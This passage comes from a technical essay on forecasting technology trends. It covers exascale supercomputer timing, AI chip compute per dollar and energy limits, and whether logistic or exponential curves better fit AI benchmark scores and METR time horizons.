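But no one could have bought a 20-megawatt exascale machine in 2018 at any price, because Summit achieved only 14.7 gigaflops per watt. Steve Scott of Cray, quoted by The Next Platform, attributed the delay to a lack of progress in energy efficiency and the slowdown in Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. However, the overall record shows that efficiency did improve, though it didn't reach the goal until about 2022.

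The Green500 list of June 2022 offers a rough check on this. Four machines passed 50 gigaflops per watt, all of them with Frontier's design. The best machine of any other design, a small system with NVIDIA accelerators, reached 41.4. If a full-size version had lost the same share of its efficiency as Frontier's design did between one rack and the full machine, it would have reached about 34.5. With efficiency improving 45% a year, that design would have needed another year to reach 50. Without the American programme, a 20-megawatt exaflop machine would probably have been possible around 2023, though it would still have needed funding.

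Technology therefore seems to have set the earliest date for a machine this efficient, and the funding arrived in time to meet it. The pandemic also affected the schedule. Frontier's builders said in insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) that supply problems were their biggest obstacle, since the machine needed 60 million parts. The forecast range was so wide that a delay of a few months would not have changed whether the forecast was correct.

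### The next thousandfold gain

Forecasters have used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate when supercomputers will reach a zettaflop, which is a thousand exaflops. In 2012, straight-line trends suggested about 2030 (HPCwire (2012)). Semiconductor Engineering extends the 2008–2023 trends and gets about 2038, with a power draw of around 200 megawatts.

That would leave 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each operation. Kogge and Dally expect a 64-bit arithmetic unit to need 2 to 3 picojoules even after further improvement, so the arithmetic alone would draw 2 to 3 gigawatts. They conclude that a zettaflop on HPL is not feasible, but that specialised chips and shorter numbers may allow a thousandfold gain on some real applications. If they are right, assuming a constant rate of change will give a wrong forecast for the zettaflop, although it worked for the exaflop.

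## Forecasting compute per dollar for AI chips

The exascale forecast used the TOP500's fixed definition of speed, 64-bit arithmetic on one benchmark. AI chips have no equivalent standard, so a forecaster has to decide which operations to count and which dollar cost to divide them by. Depending on these choices, results for the same chip can differ a hundredfold.

### Defining the measure

Nvidia's B200 shows how much each choice matters. It is an accelerator, a chip that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its peak speed as 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.)

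The B200 has no true list price. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a chip of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. He later explained that the price would vary because Nvidia would not sell the chip alone. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the profit margin at about 80%, which implies a price of $32,000.

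The table starts from the peak 4-bit speed and that price, then changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Billions of operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed, $32,000 | 281 |
| 8-bit speed | 141 |
| 16-bit speed | 70 |
| 40% of peak speed | 113 |
| Cost of a full data centre | 141 |
| Production cost | 1,406 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit rows use the rule from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. The 40% is an assumption. Real jobs run below peak speed because chips have to wait for data.

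The data-centre row doubles the price of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon site in New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, about twice what an H100 cost in 2025. Amazon designs its own chips, so this ratio is only a rough guide for a site that uses B200s.

Estimates of compute per dollar can differ a hundredfold depending on which operations and costs they include. Counting 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed and including the cost of the whole data centre gives 14 billion operations per second per dollar, while dividing peak 4-bit speed by the chip's production cost gives 1,406 billion. At recent rates of progress, compute per dollar would take more than eleven years to grow that much.

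Renting a chip buys a number of operations rather than a speed in operations per second. If a cloud company rents out a B200 for $4 an hour, five years of use costs about $175,000, more than five times the price of the chip. But the rent also covers the server, building, electricity, idle time and the cloud company's profit. A forecaster can't join a series of rents to a series of purchase prices without adjusting for all of these.

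A measure of achieved performance would be closer to what buyers want. Tom's Hardware describes the InferenceMAX benchmark, which measures the cost of producing a million tokens. This cost depends on how many users the chip serves at once, since serving more raises total output but slows the response to each user. A forecaster using the benchmark would have to hold the speed per user constant.

Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number to avoid choosing a number format. The B200 scores 36,000 trillion whether we count 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations or 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead uses 32-bit operations and purchase prices in 2024 dollars. Developers have largely moved to shorter numbers, so a 32-bit series misses much of the performance gain in the chips they have bought.

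### Recent trends

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, measured in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, and the growth rate without the inflation adjustment is 45%. The estimates use quarterly data on 24 chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

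Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched from the H100 and H200 to Blackwell chips. Epoch calculated the interval by resampling the 12 quarters, but the quarters are not independent evidence, because that one switch produced most of the rise. The uncertainty about the next three years is therefore wider than the interval.

The average can also rise while the frontier stays flat. The best value in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, which appeared in the third quarter of 2024 with 5.7 times the H100's performance per dollar. No chip had surpassed it by the end of 2025, yet the average dollar spent that year bought 91% more performance than in 2024.

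The percentage growth rate of this average rose, so an ordinary logistic, whose percentage growth rate only falls, can't describe it. But a logistic describes the switch to Blackwell, a substitution of the kind that Fisher and Pry studied, fairly well. According to Epoch's spending figures, Blackwell's share of purchases was 20% in the last quarter of 2024, then 47%, 60%, 72% and 79% in the next four quarters. Much of the growth in 2025 came from this one-off switch, so anyone extending the 49% trend is assuming that another generation will arrive in time to continue it.

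Older studies found slower growth. Epoch's 2022 study of 470 graphics cards found that compute per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. A copy of Epoch's 2023 hardware report on Longterm Wiki gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. The recent rate is faster partly because the older studies compared individual chips, while the new one follows spending.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch's 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies growth of 29% a year. It also reports that the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32% a year. A forecaster should try both 29% and 40%.

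Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, often limits how fast a model can answer. The 2023 report found that bandwidth per chip grew 18% a year, doubling only every 4.1 years. It has grown faster since then, from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on the B200.

The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown much faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI. This is mainly because companies bought more chips. Epoch's 90% interval of 4.0 to 4.5 covers only uncertainty about which versions of each chip were sold.

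Because of such limits, compute per dollar can fail to reflect useful progress. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its peak speed is no higher, but it has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, says that the H200 ran one large language model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar gap across the industry, where capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

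### A ceiling from physics

An S-curve for energy efficiency can take its ceiling from physics. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most operations per joule that CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, could ever perform. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

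energy per operation = QN + CLNV²

Here Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched, which they assume is also the number of wires charged. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. They chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew values at random from these ranges.

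Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They intend this estimate as an upper bound for highly optimised chips.

A B200 that draws 1,000 watts performs 9 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule. The ceiling is 522 times higher, which leaves 9.0 doublings.

The same calculation for 16-bit operations leaves only 7.0 doublings. Ho and colleagues assume that the minimum energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so their ceiling is 16 times lower for 16-bit operations than for 4-bit ones. The B200's actual performance falls only by a factor of 4, which leaves less room for improvement. For the H100, they used the 16-bit comparison and found room for a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings.

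If efficiency is now growing by 40% a year and can double 7.0 more times, a logistic curve would reach its inflection point in 2038. If efficiency is doubling every 2.7 years and can double 9.0 more times, the inflection point would come in 2048. An error of one standard deviation in the ceiling would move either date by five or six years. At an initial growth rate of 40% a year, though, a logistic forecast for 2029 is only 1% to 3% below an exponential one.

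The limit applies to digital chips that store data as electric charge, keep memory and logic separate, and lose nearly all the energy used in each switch as heat. Reversible chips, which would recover some of that energy, could exceed the limit. A forecaster should therefore state in advance that such chips belong to a different curve.

A limit on energy efficiency does not determine the limit on price, because electricity is a small part of the cost. A B200 running at 1,000 watts for five years uses about $4,400 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Ho and colleagues use. Adding the $32,000 chip brings the total to about $36,400. If chips reached the efficiency limit but cost the same for a given speed, the total would fall by only 12%.

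Chips could also keep getting cheaper after their efficiency stopped improving. Even if they were free, their electricity would still cost money, so the energy ceiling and the price of electricity together limit how many operations a dollar can buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that limit is about 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations per dollar, some 4,300 times what a B200 running at peak speed for five years delivers per dollar. But there is no comparable physical limit on speed per dollar of purchase price, so an S-curve for that measure still needs a guessed ceiling.

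### From Moore's law to AI chips

Frontier analysis doesn't need a ceiling, and researchers had applied it to processors by 2002. In *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis* (DEA), Anderson, Färe and colleagues (2002) objected that Moore's law describes only the number of transistors, one aspect of a microprocessor. They used DEA to measure progress on several aspects together.

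Their model revised an earlier one that assumed every product was state of the art at release. It also measured the time between an old product and the frontier using a weighted average, an early form of the effective date. Both changes matter for AI chips because makers often release cheaper or more specialised chips that are well behind the fastest.

For AI chips, the natural inputs are price and power. The outputs could be speed at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, memory size and memory bandwidth. With only 24 chips, using all of these measures would put too many chips on the frontier, so a forecaster should drop the number formats that buyers in the chosen market don't use.

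Four segments seem likely:

- **Training chips** need high speed and fast links to other chips. The usual specifications for a single chip leave out the links, so the forecaster may have to add them as an output.
- **Inference chips**, which run finished models, need a lot of memory and bandwidth. The H200 is an example.
- **Consumer cards** are cheap but have little memory. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 32 GB and 575 watts. At its launch price of $1,999, it delivers about 50% more speed per dollar than a B200 but only a sixth as much per watt.
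- **Cloud companies' own chips**, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, have no sale price in most of the data, only an estimated cost.

Forecasters should use the data to decide whether training and inference chips are separate segments. If their comparison mixes contain the same products, the chips belong in one segment.

### A frontier of six accelerators

The table gives specifications, mostly from SemiAnalysis, for six Nvidia and AMD accelerators. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. Chips without 4-bit circuits can process 4-bit numbers at their 8-bit speed, so the table also lists that speed as their 4-bit speed.

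| Chip | Year | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 2,615 | 2,615 | 192 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 | 8.0 |

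Comparable prices for the AMD chips are hard to find, so the analysis gives every chip the same input, as in the fighter-jet study. For now, it therefore measures performance per chip rather than per dollar.

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 uses the first four chips to predict the release dates of the last two, with 8-bit speed, memory and bandwidth as outputs. The MI300X has the most memory, and the B200 leads on speed and bandwidth, so both are on the frontier. The H200 is never on it, because the older MI300X beats it on all three measures. Yet buyers spent almost $20 billion on H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024. Published specifications leave out software, which strongly affects real performance.

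The H100 is the only superseded chip that can provide a rate. The best comparison mix, 98% B200 and 2% MI300X, beats it by a factor of 2.25. The mix's effective date is almost exactly 2024, two years after the H100, so the rate of change is a factor of 1.51 per year. Both segments get this rate because one superseded chip isn't enough to show that they move at different speeds.

At this rate, the forecast release dates are 2024.4 for the MI355X and 2024.1 for the B300. Both came out in 2025. Adding 4-bit speed as a fourth output moves the forecasts to 2024.7 and 2025.0, but two chips are too few to show that this model is better.

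Repeating the calculation in 2025 with all six chips gives a much lower rate. The MI355X improves on the MI300X by a factor of only 1.5 over two years, because its memory grew more slowly than its speed. The B200 provides no rate, because both newer chips have the same bandwidth as it does and the DEA score counts only improvements that apply to every output. The average rate is about 1.3. With so few chips, a single year of new data can cut the estimated growth from about 50% to about 30%.

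To forecast compute per dollar, the forecaster enters price as the input. Constant returns to scale are a reasonable approximation, although linking several small chips takes time and money. The H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022. A $32,000 B200 provides 2.39 times as much compute per dollar, which implies improvement by a factor of 1.55 a year. Mistakenly using the H100's 2025 price of $26,000 would lower that rate to 1.35, so TFDEA needs release prices. Epoch AI's database of more than 180 accelerators takes these from news reports and price archives, but it has many gaps.

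### How shorter numbers affect the forecast

If a forecaster records only the highest speed in any number format, the move to shorter formats looks like a sudden jump. The B200's 4-bit speed is 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, which over two years is growth of 113% a year. When both chips are measured at 8 bits, growth is 51% a year. Over six years, speed would increase 94-fold at the first rate and 12-fold at the second.

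Much of the past growth in speed came from changes like this. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that raw operations per second had grown by about 20% a year, and that new number formats and tensor cores (circuits built for neural network arithmetic) had added more. Estimates of growth within a single format also differ. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) implies 35% a year, while R&D World quotes a report that gives 43% for 16-bit arithmetic.

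Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and according to Epoch's 2026 overview, they have little or no room to shrink further. A forecaster should therefore project speed within one format and add any future format change as a separate step.

A new number format can add a segment to the frontier. If only 8-bit speed, memory and bandwidth count, the MI355X matches or beats every other chip in the table. If 4-bit speed counts too, the B300 has its own segment, because no other chip comes near its 13,500 trillion operations per second. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits, so this segment has no value to a buyer whose work needs 8-bit numbers.

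Multiplying by the number of bits, as Epoch does, removes the jump only if a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. But the GB300, a version of the B300 for large linked systems, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. In Epoch's data, it delivers 32% more performance per dollar than the earlier GB200. Since its 4-bit speed is 50% higher, this implies that it costs about 13% more. The two chips are equally fast at 8 bits, so the GB300 delivers about 12% less performance per dollar at that precision.

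### Scarcity and profit margins

The main objection to any trend in compute per dollar is that prices also reflect shortages and profits. If Nvidia cut its margin from 80% to 50%, a B200 would cost $12,800 instead of $32,000, and compute per dollar would rise 2.5-fold without any change in the chip. That equals 2.3 years of growth at 49% a year.

Part of the recent improvement in compute per dollar has come from lower profit margins. SemiAnalysis puts the H100's gross margin above 85%, so an H100 sold for $30,000 cost less than $4,500 to make. By Epoch's measure, the B200 is 2.27 times as powerful as the H100. Performance rose 2.13-fold per dollar of price, but at most 1.60-fold per dollar of production cost. The rest of the gain per dollar of price came from the B200's lower margin, if the production cost estimates for the two chips are comparable.

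Export rules have also affected prices. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but buyers had few alternatives and still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. A frontier that treated the H20 as an ordinary new product would correctly place it far behind on speed, but an average weighted by spending counts these purchases as a fall in performance per dollar.

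Forecasters can exclude the chip designer's margin by using production costs, but they have to do so for every chip. Epoch uses sale prices for Nvidia and procurement costs for Google and Amazon, which makes the TPU v6e look cheap. At the end of 2025, it delivered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But the B200 would score 9.2 at its production cost. This comparison is inexact because Google's costs include its manufacturing partner's margin, but it removes most of the TPU's apparent advantage.

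Estimates of production cost are also uncertain. For the B200, Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the processor dies work and that 65% to 95% of the finished packages pass their tests. The estimate leaves out research, software and networking. Buyers pay for these through the price, so production cost can't be used to predict what a data centre will spend.

Shortages also affect production costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a memory shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Memory's share of component costs grew from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because new chips carry more memory. The B200's memory costs $2,900, so if memory prices doubled, the chip's production cost would rise by 45% with no change in technology.

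A forecaster can separate progress from scarcity by valuing components at constant prices, such as $15 per gigabyte of memory in every year. The resulting trend would measure how efficiently designers turn components into computing power. A data-centre planner would then have to forecast memory prices and Nvidia's margin separately.

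## S-curves for benchmark scores and time horizons

Fitting an S-curve to compute per dollar requires guessing the ceiling, but a benchmark score has a maximum by definition. There is also reason to expect scores to follow an S-curve over time, even without a theory of how technologies mature.

### Why scores trace an S-curve

The equation that Ho and colleagues use for whole benchmarks also works for a model's chance of solving a single test item:

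chance = σ(α(C − D))

If the capability C of the best models grows by g units a year, the gap between C and the item's difficulty D equals g(t − t₀), where t₀ is the date when capability matches difficulty. The equation becomes

chance = σ(αg(t − t₀))

This is a logistic curve in time, with a ceiling of 100%, an inflection point at t₀ and a steepness of αg. Capability grows at the same pace before and after t₀. The yearly gains shrink near the ceiling only because the chance of success has little room left to rise.

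A benchmark score averages over many items. If the items' difficulties cluster around one level, the average stays close to a logistic curve as model capability rises, and a wider spread of difficulties makes the curve shallower. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models grows by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores rise from 10% to 90% in two years on a test with a slope α of 4 and in eight years on a test with a slope of 1.

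If the item difficulties fall into two separate groups, the score can stall halfway. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 1 and half have a difficulty of 4, all with a slope of 4. As capability rises from 2 to 3, which takes almost two years, the score rises only from 49% to 51%. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve at that point would probably put the ceiling at about 50%, even though the score would soon start to climb again.

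A forecaster can check whether a flattening score p means that progress has slowed by converting it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On a test with one cluster of items, log-odds rise in a straight line as long as capability grows steadily, even when the score has almost stopped rising. If the log-odds level off too, either capability growth has slowed or the score is approaching a ceiling below 100%.

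### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI extends the series beyond a used-up test by connecting benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them.

Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test. Model Q scores 88% on the same test and 12% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The log-odds of 88% are 2, so Q's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty. The log-odds of 12% are −2, so the hard test's difficulty is 2 units above Q's capability. A third model, R, scores 50% on the hard test. R is therefore 4 units more capable than P, although P and R have no test in common.

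Ho and colleagues fitted S-curves to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models add few links between benchmarks. They used least squares to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The fit did not use release dates, so the steady rise in capability they found is not a product of the method.

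The links are reliable only to the extent that one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the fit, since splitting one into two similar halves would double its influence.

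The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warned that they had probably overestimated how hard these were, because most of the scores were close to zero. The hardest benchmarks in the data, including FrontierMath Tier 4, seemed to be well beyond the best models of late 2025, but less than a year later OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4.

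A low score is a poor guide to when models will reach 50% on a test, because the same score is consistent with different combinations of difficulty and slope. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.9. If the slope is 4, the test's difficulty is 0.97 units above the model's capability, and at 0.55 units a year the best models will reach 50% in 1.8 years. If the slope is 2, the gap is 1.95 units and the wait is 3.5 years. Chance adds to the uncertainty because 2% on a 50-question test is one right answer, and two more by luck would raise the log-odds by 1.1, or half a year of progress at a slope of 4.

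### Fitting a score by hand

The table shows what an early fit can miss. It gives the scores that five models would get on a made-up test with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.2, using Ho and colleagues' capability estimates. The last three models are set to high reasoning effort.

| Model | Release | Capability | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | −2.40 | 8% |
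| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | −1.56 | 17% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.32 | 58% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 1.24 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 86% |

A forecaster in June 2024 has only the first two scores. The log-odds have risen by 0.84 in 1.27 years, or 0.66 a year. At that rate, they will rise the remaining 1.56 to reach zero, where the score is 50%, in October 2026. o1 passed 50% in December 2024, almost two years sooner. The same line gives 31% for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 86%.

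Two models are too few to establish a reliable trend. In the longer series that Ho and colleagues compiled, capability grew by 0.35 units a year up to April 2024, which is 1.4 a year in log-odds on this test. A forecast that again starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but uses this rate would have reached 50% in July 2025. This is much closer, but still seven months late, and the forecast for GPT-5's release date is only 51%.

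The forecasts failed because capability did not grow steadily. Ho and colleagues found a change point in April 2024, after which the growth rate roughly doubled to 0.69 units a year. They link the faster growth to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their evidence for the change point is suggestive at best, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none.

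From o1 to GPT-5, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.2 a year. At that rate, the score would reach 98% in August 2026 and 99.8% a year later. The yearly gain in the score would fall from 12 percentage points to less than 2, even though capability would rise by 0.55 units each year.

### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty items lower a benchmark's ceiling, because a better model gains nothing on an item whose answer key is wrong or whose checking program rejects correct answers. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, citing reviews of SWE-bench Verified and of OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer.

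Suppose that 10 of the 100 items on a test are faulty, so the best possible score is 90%. The best model solves half of the sound items in the first year, and its odds of solving them then quadruple every year. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faults fits a line to the ordinary log-odds of the first two scores.

| Year | Actual score | Forecast with a ceiling of 100% | Yearly gain in ordinary log-odds |
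|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | – | – |
| 2 | 72% | – | 1.15 |
| 3 | 85% | 89% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 89% | 96% | 0.34 |

By year four, the gain in log-odds has fallen by more than two-thirds, so the forecaster might conclude that capability is levelling off. The quantity to plot is ln(p/(m − p)), where m is the correct ceiling, and it rises by 1.39 every year.

Forecasters can't estimate m from the scores alone until the scores have nearly reached it, because of the ceiling problem described earlier. Someone therefore has to inspect the benchmark items before the forecast is made, starting with those that every strong model fails, since they include most of the faulty ones. If the inspection comes later, the forecaster can explain away any disappointing score by finding more faults.

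If a model scores above the supposed ceiling, either the audit was wrong or the model has learned the faulty answers, perhaps because the test was in its training data.

### From scores to time horizons

METR estimates a time horizon with almost the same equation that Ho and colleagues use. For each AI model, it fits

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. A steady rise in capability, which produces an S-curve in a benchmark score, therefore produces exponential growth in the time horizon.

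A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results. Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a later analysis by METR (2026), which also reports a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

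| Model | Release | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
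| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 | – |

On the new suite, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models, it has doubled every 196 days. The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out after METR had published these rates, so its time horizon is a small test of them. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give forecasts of 6.8, 9.3 and 14.7 hours for February 2026. METR measured 12.0 hours, so exponential forecasts based on recent data were about right, while the forecast based on all the data was 43% too low.

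METR prefers an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It also objects to fitting a logistic curve because early data constrain the ceiling so poorly.

### A fitted ceiling for time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the old-suite time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that growth passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

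That date implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at the inflection point. The nearest models before and after that date were o3, at 94 minutes in April, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the inflection point was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

The fit had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they calculated the errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to logarithms.

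Because the fit measures errors in minutes, even a large proportional error on an old model has little effect. A logistic with this ceiling and inflection point needs a steepness of about 3.5 per year to pass close to both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That curve gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of about five seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of more than 60, but this error counts no more than a five-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In practice, the handful of models released in 2025 determined the fit.

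Later models soon exceeded the 200-minute ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the old suite, so the change of tasks can't explain that result, although its interval included values below 200. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the new suite, 3.6 times the ceiling. The new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 310 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon above 16 hours.

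Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, in which two technologies multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fit put the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. In this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would level off.

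They support this with a theorem about a simplified version, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Far below its ceiling, each curve adds its own steepness to the overall growth rate, and this contribution fades once the curve passes its inflection point. With two curves of steepness k, the horizon first grows at a rate of 2k, then k, then hardly at all. This explains how growth can look exponential for a long time before it stops. However, the growth rate in the simplified version can only fall, whereas METR's series has sped up. The fitted version can speed up, because reasoning starts to matter only when γ₂r is no longer small compared with 1.

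This second curve stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026, so the two made nearly the same forecast for early 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every 196 days gives a time horizon of 3.8 hours for February, or 5.9 hours after adding 55% for the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice the adjusted forecast. Both curves were therefore too low before the second one's predicted slowdown began.

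Ge and colleagues offer their curves tentatively. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are. The later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, is more assertive. Its title changes the earlier question into the statement that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", and its abstract still claims that the inflection point has passed. It also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

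The new measurements are strong evidence against the 200-minute ceiling, but they barely weaken the general idea of a plateau. The theory allows a breakthrough to start another S-curve, and that may have happened. But nobody specified beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, so the models that exceeded the forecast don't support the theory.

### How far METR can measure

The length of METR's tasks limits the time horizons it can measure. None takes longer than 30 hours, and according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the others.

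The shortage is already visible in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, the model should solve 37% of tasks that take a person 30 hours. METR thus has no tasks that the model should fail nearly every time, so the lower end of the fitted curve comes from the formula instead of data.

METR's analysis of its own modelling choices tried several alternatives. The table shows their effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

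| Analysis | 50% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 |

Improving the model's record on short tasks shortens its estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will solve very short tasks almost every time. Occasional failures on these tasks make the fitted slope shallower, which stretches the curve to the right and moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

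The drop on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter, since most of it comes from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

The correction for task lengths addresses a selection effect. The largest of many noisy values tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The size of the correction is very uncertain because it requires extrapolating to noise-free data.

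Even 5.3 hours, or about 320 minutes, is above the ceiling that Ge and colleagues' logistic implies, and just above the 310-minute ceiling that allows for the new tasks. But the margin is narrow for a result that depends on so many choices. Mythos Preview strengthens the case against the ceiling, even without a precise figure.

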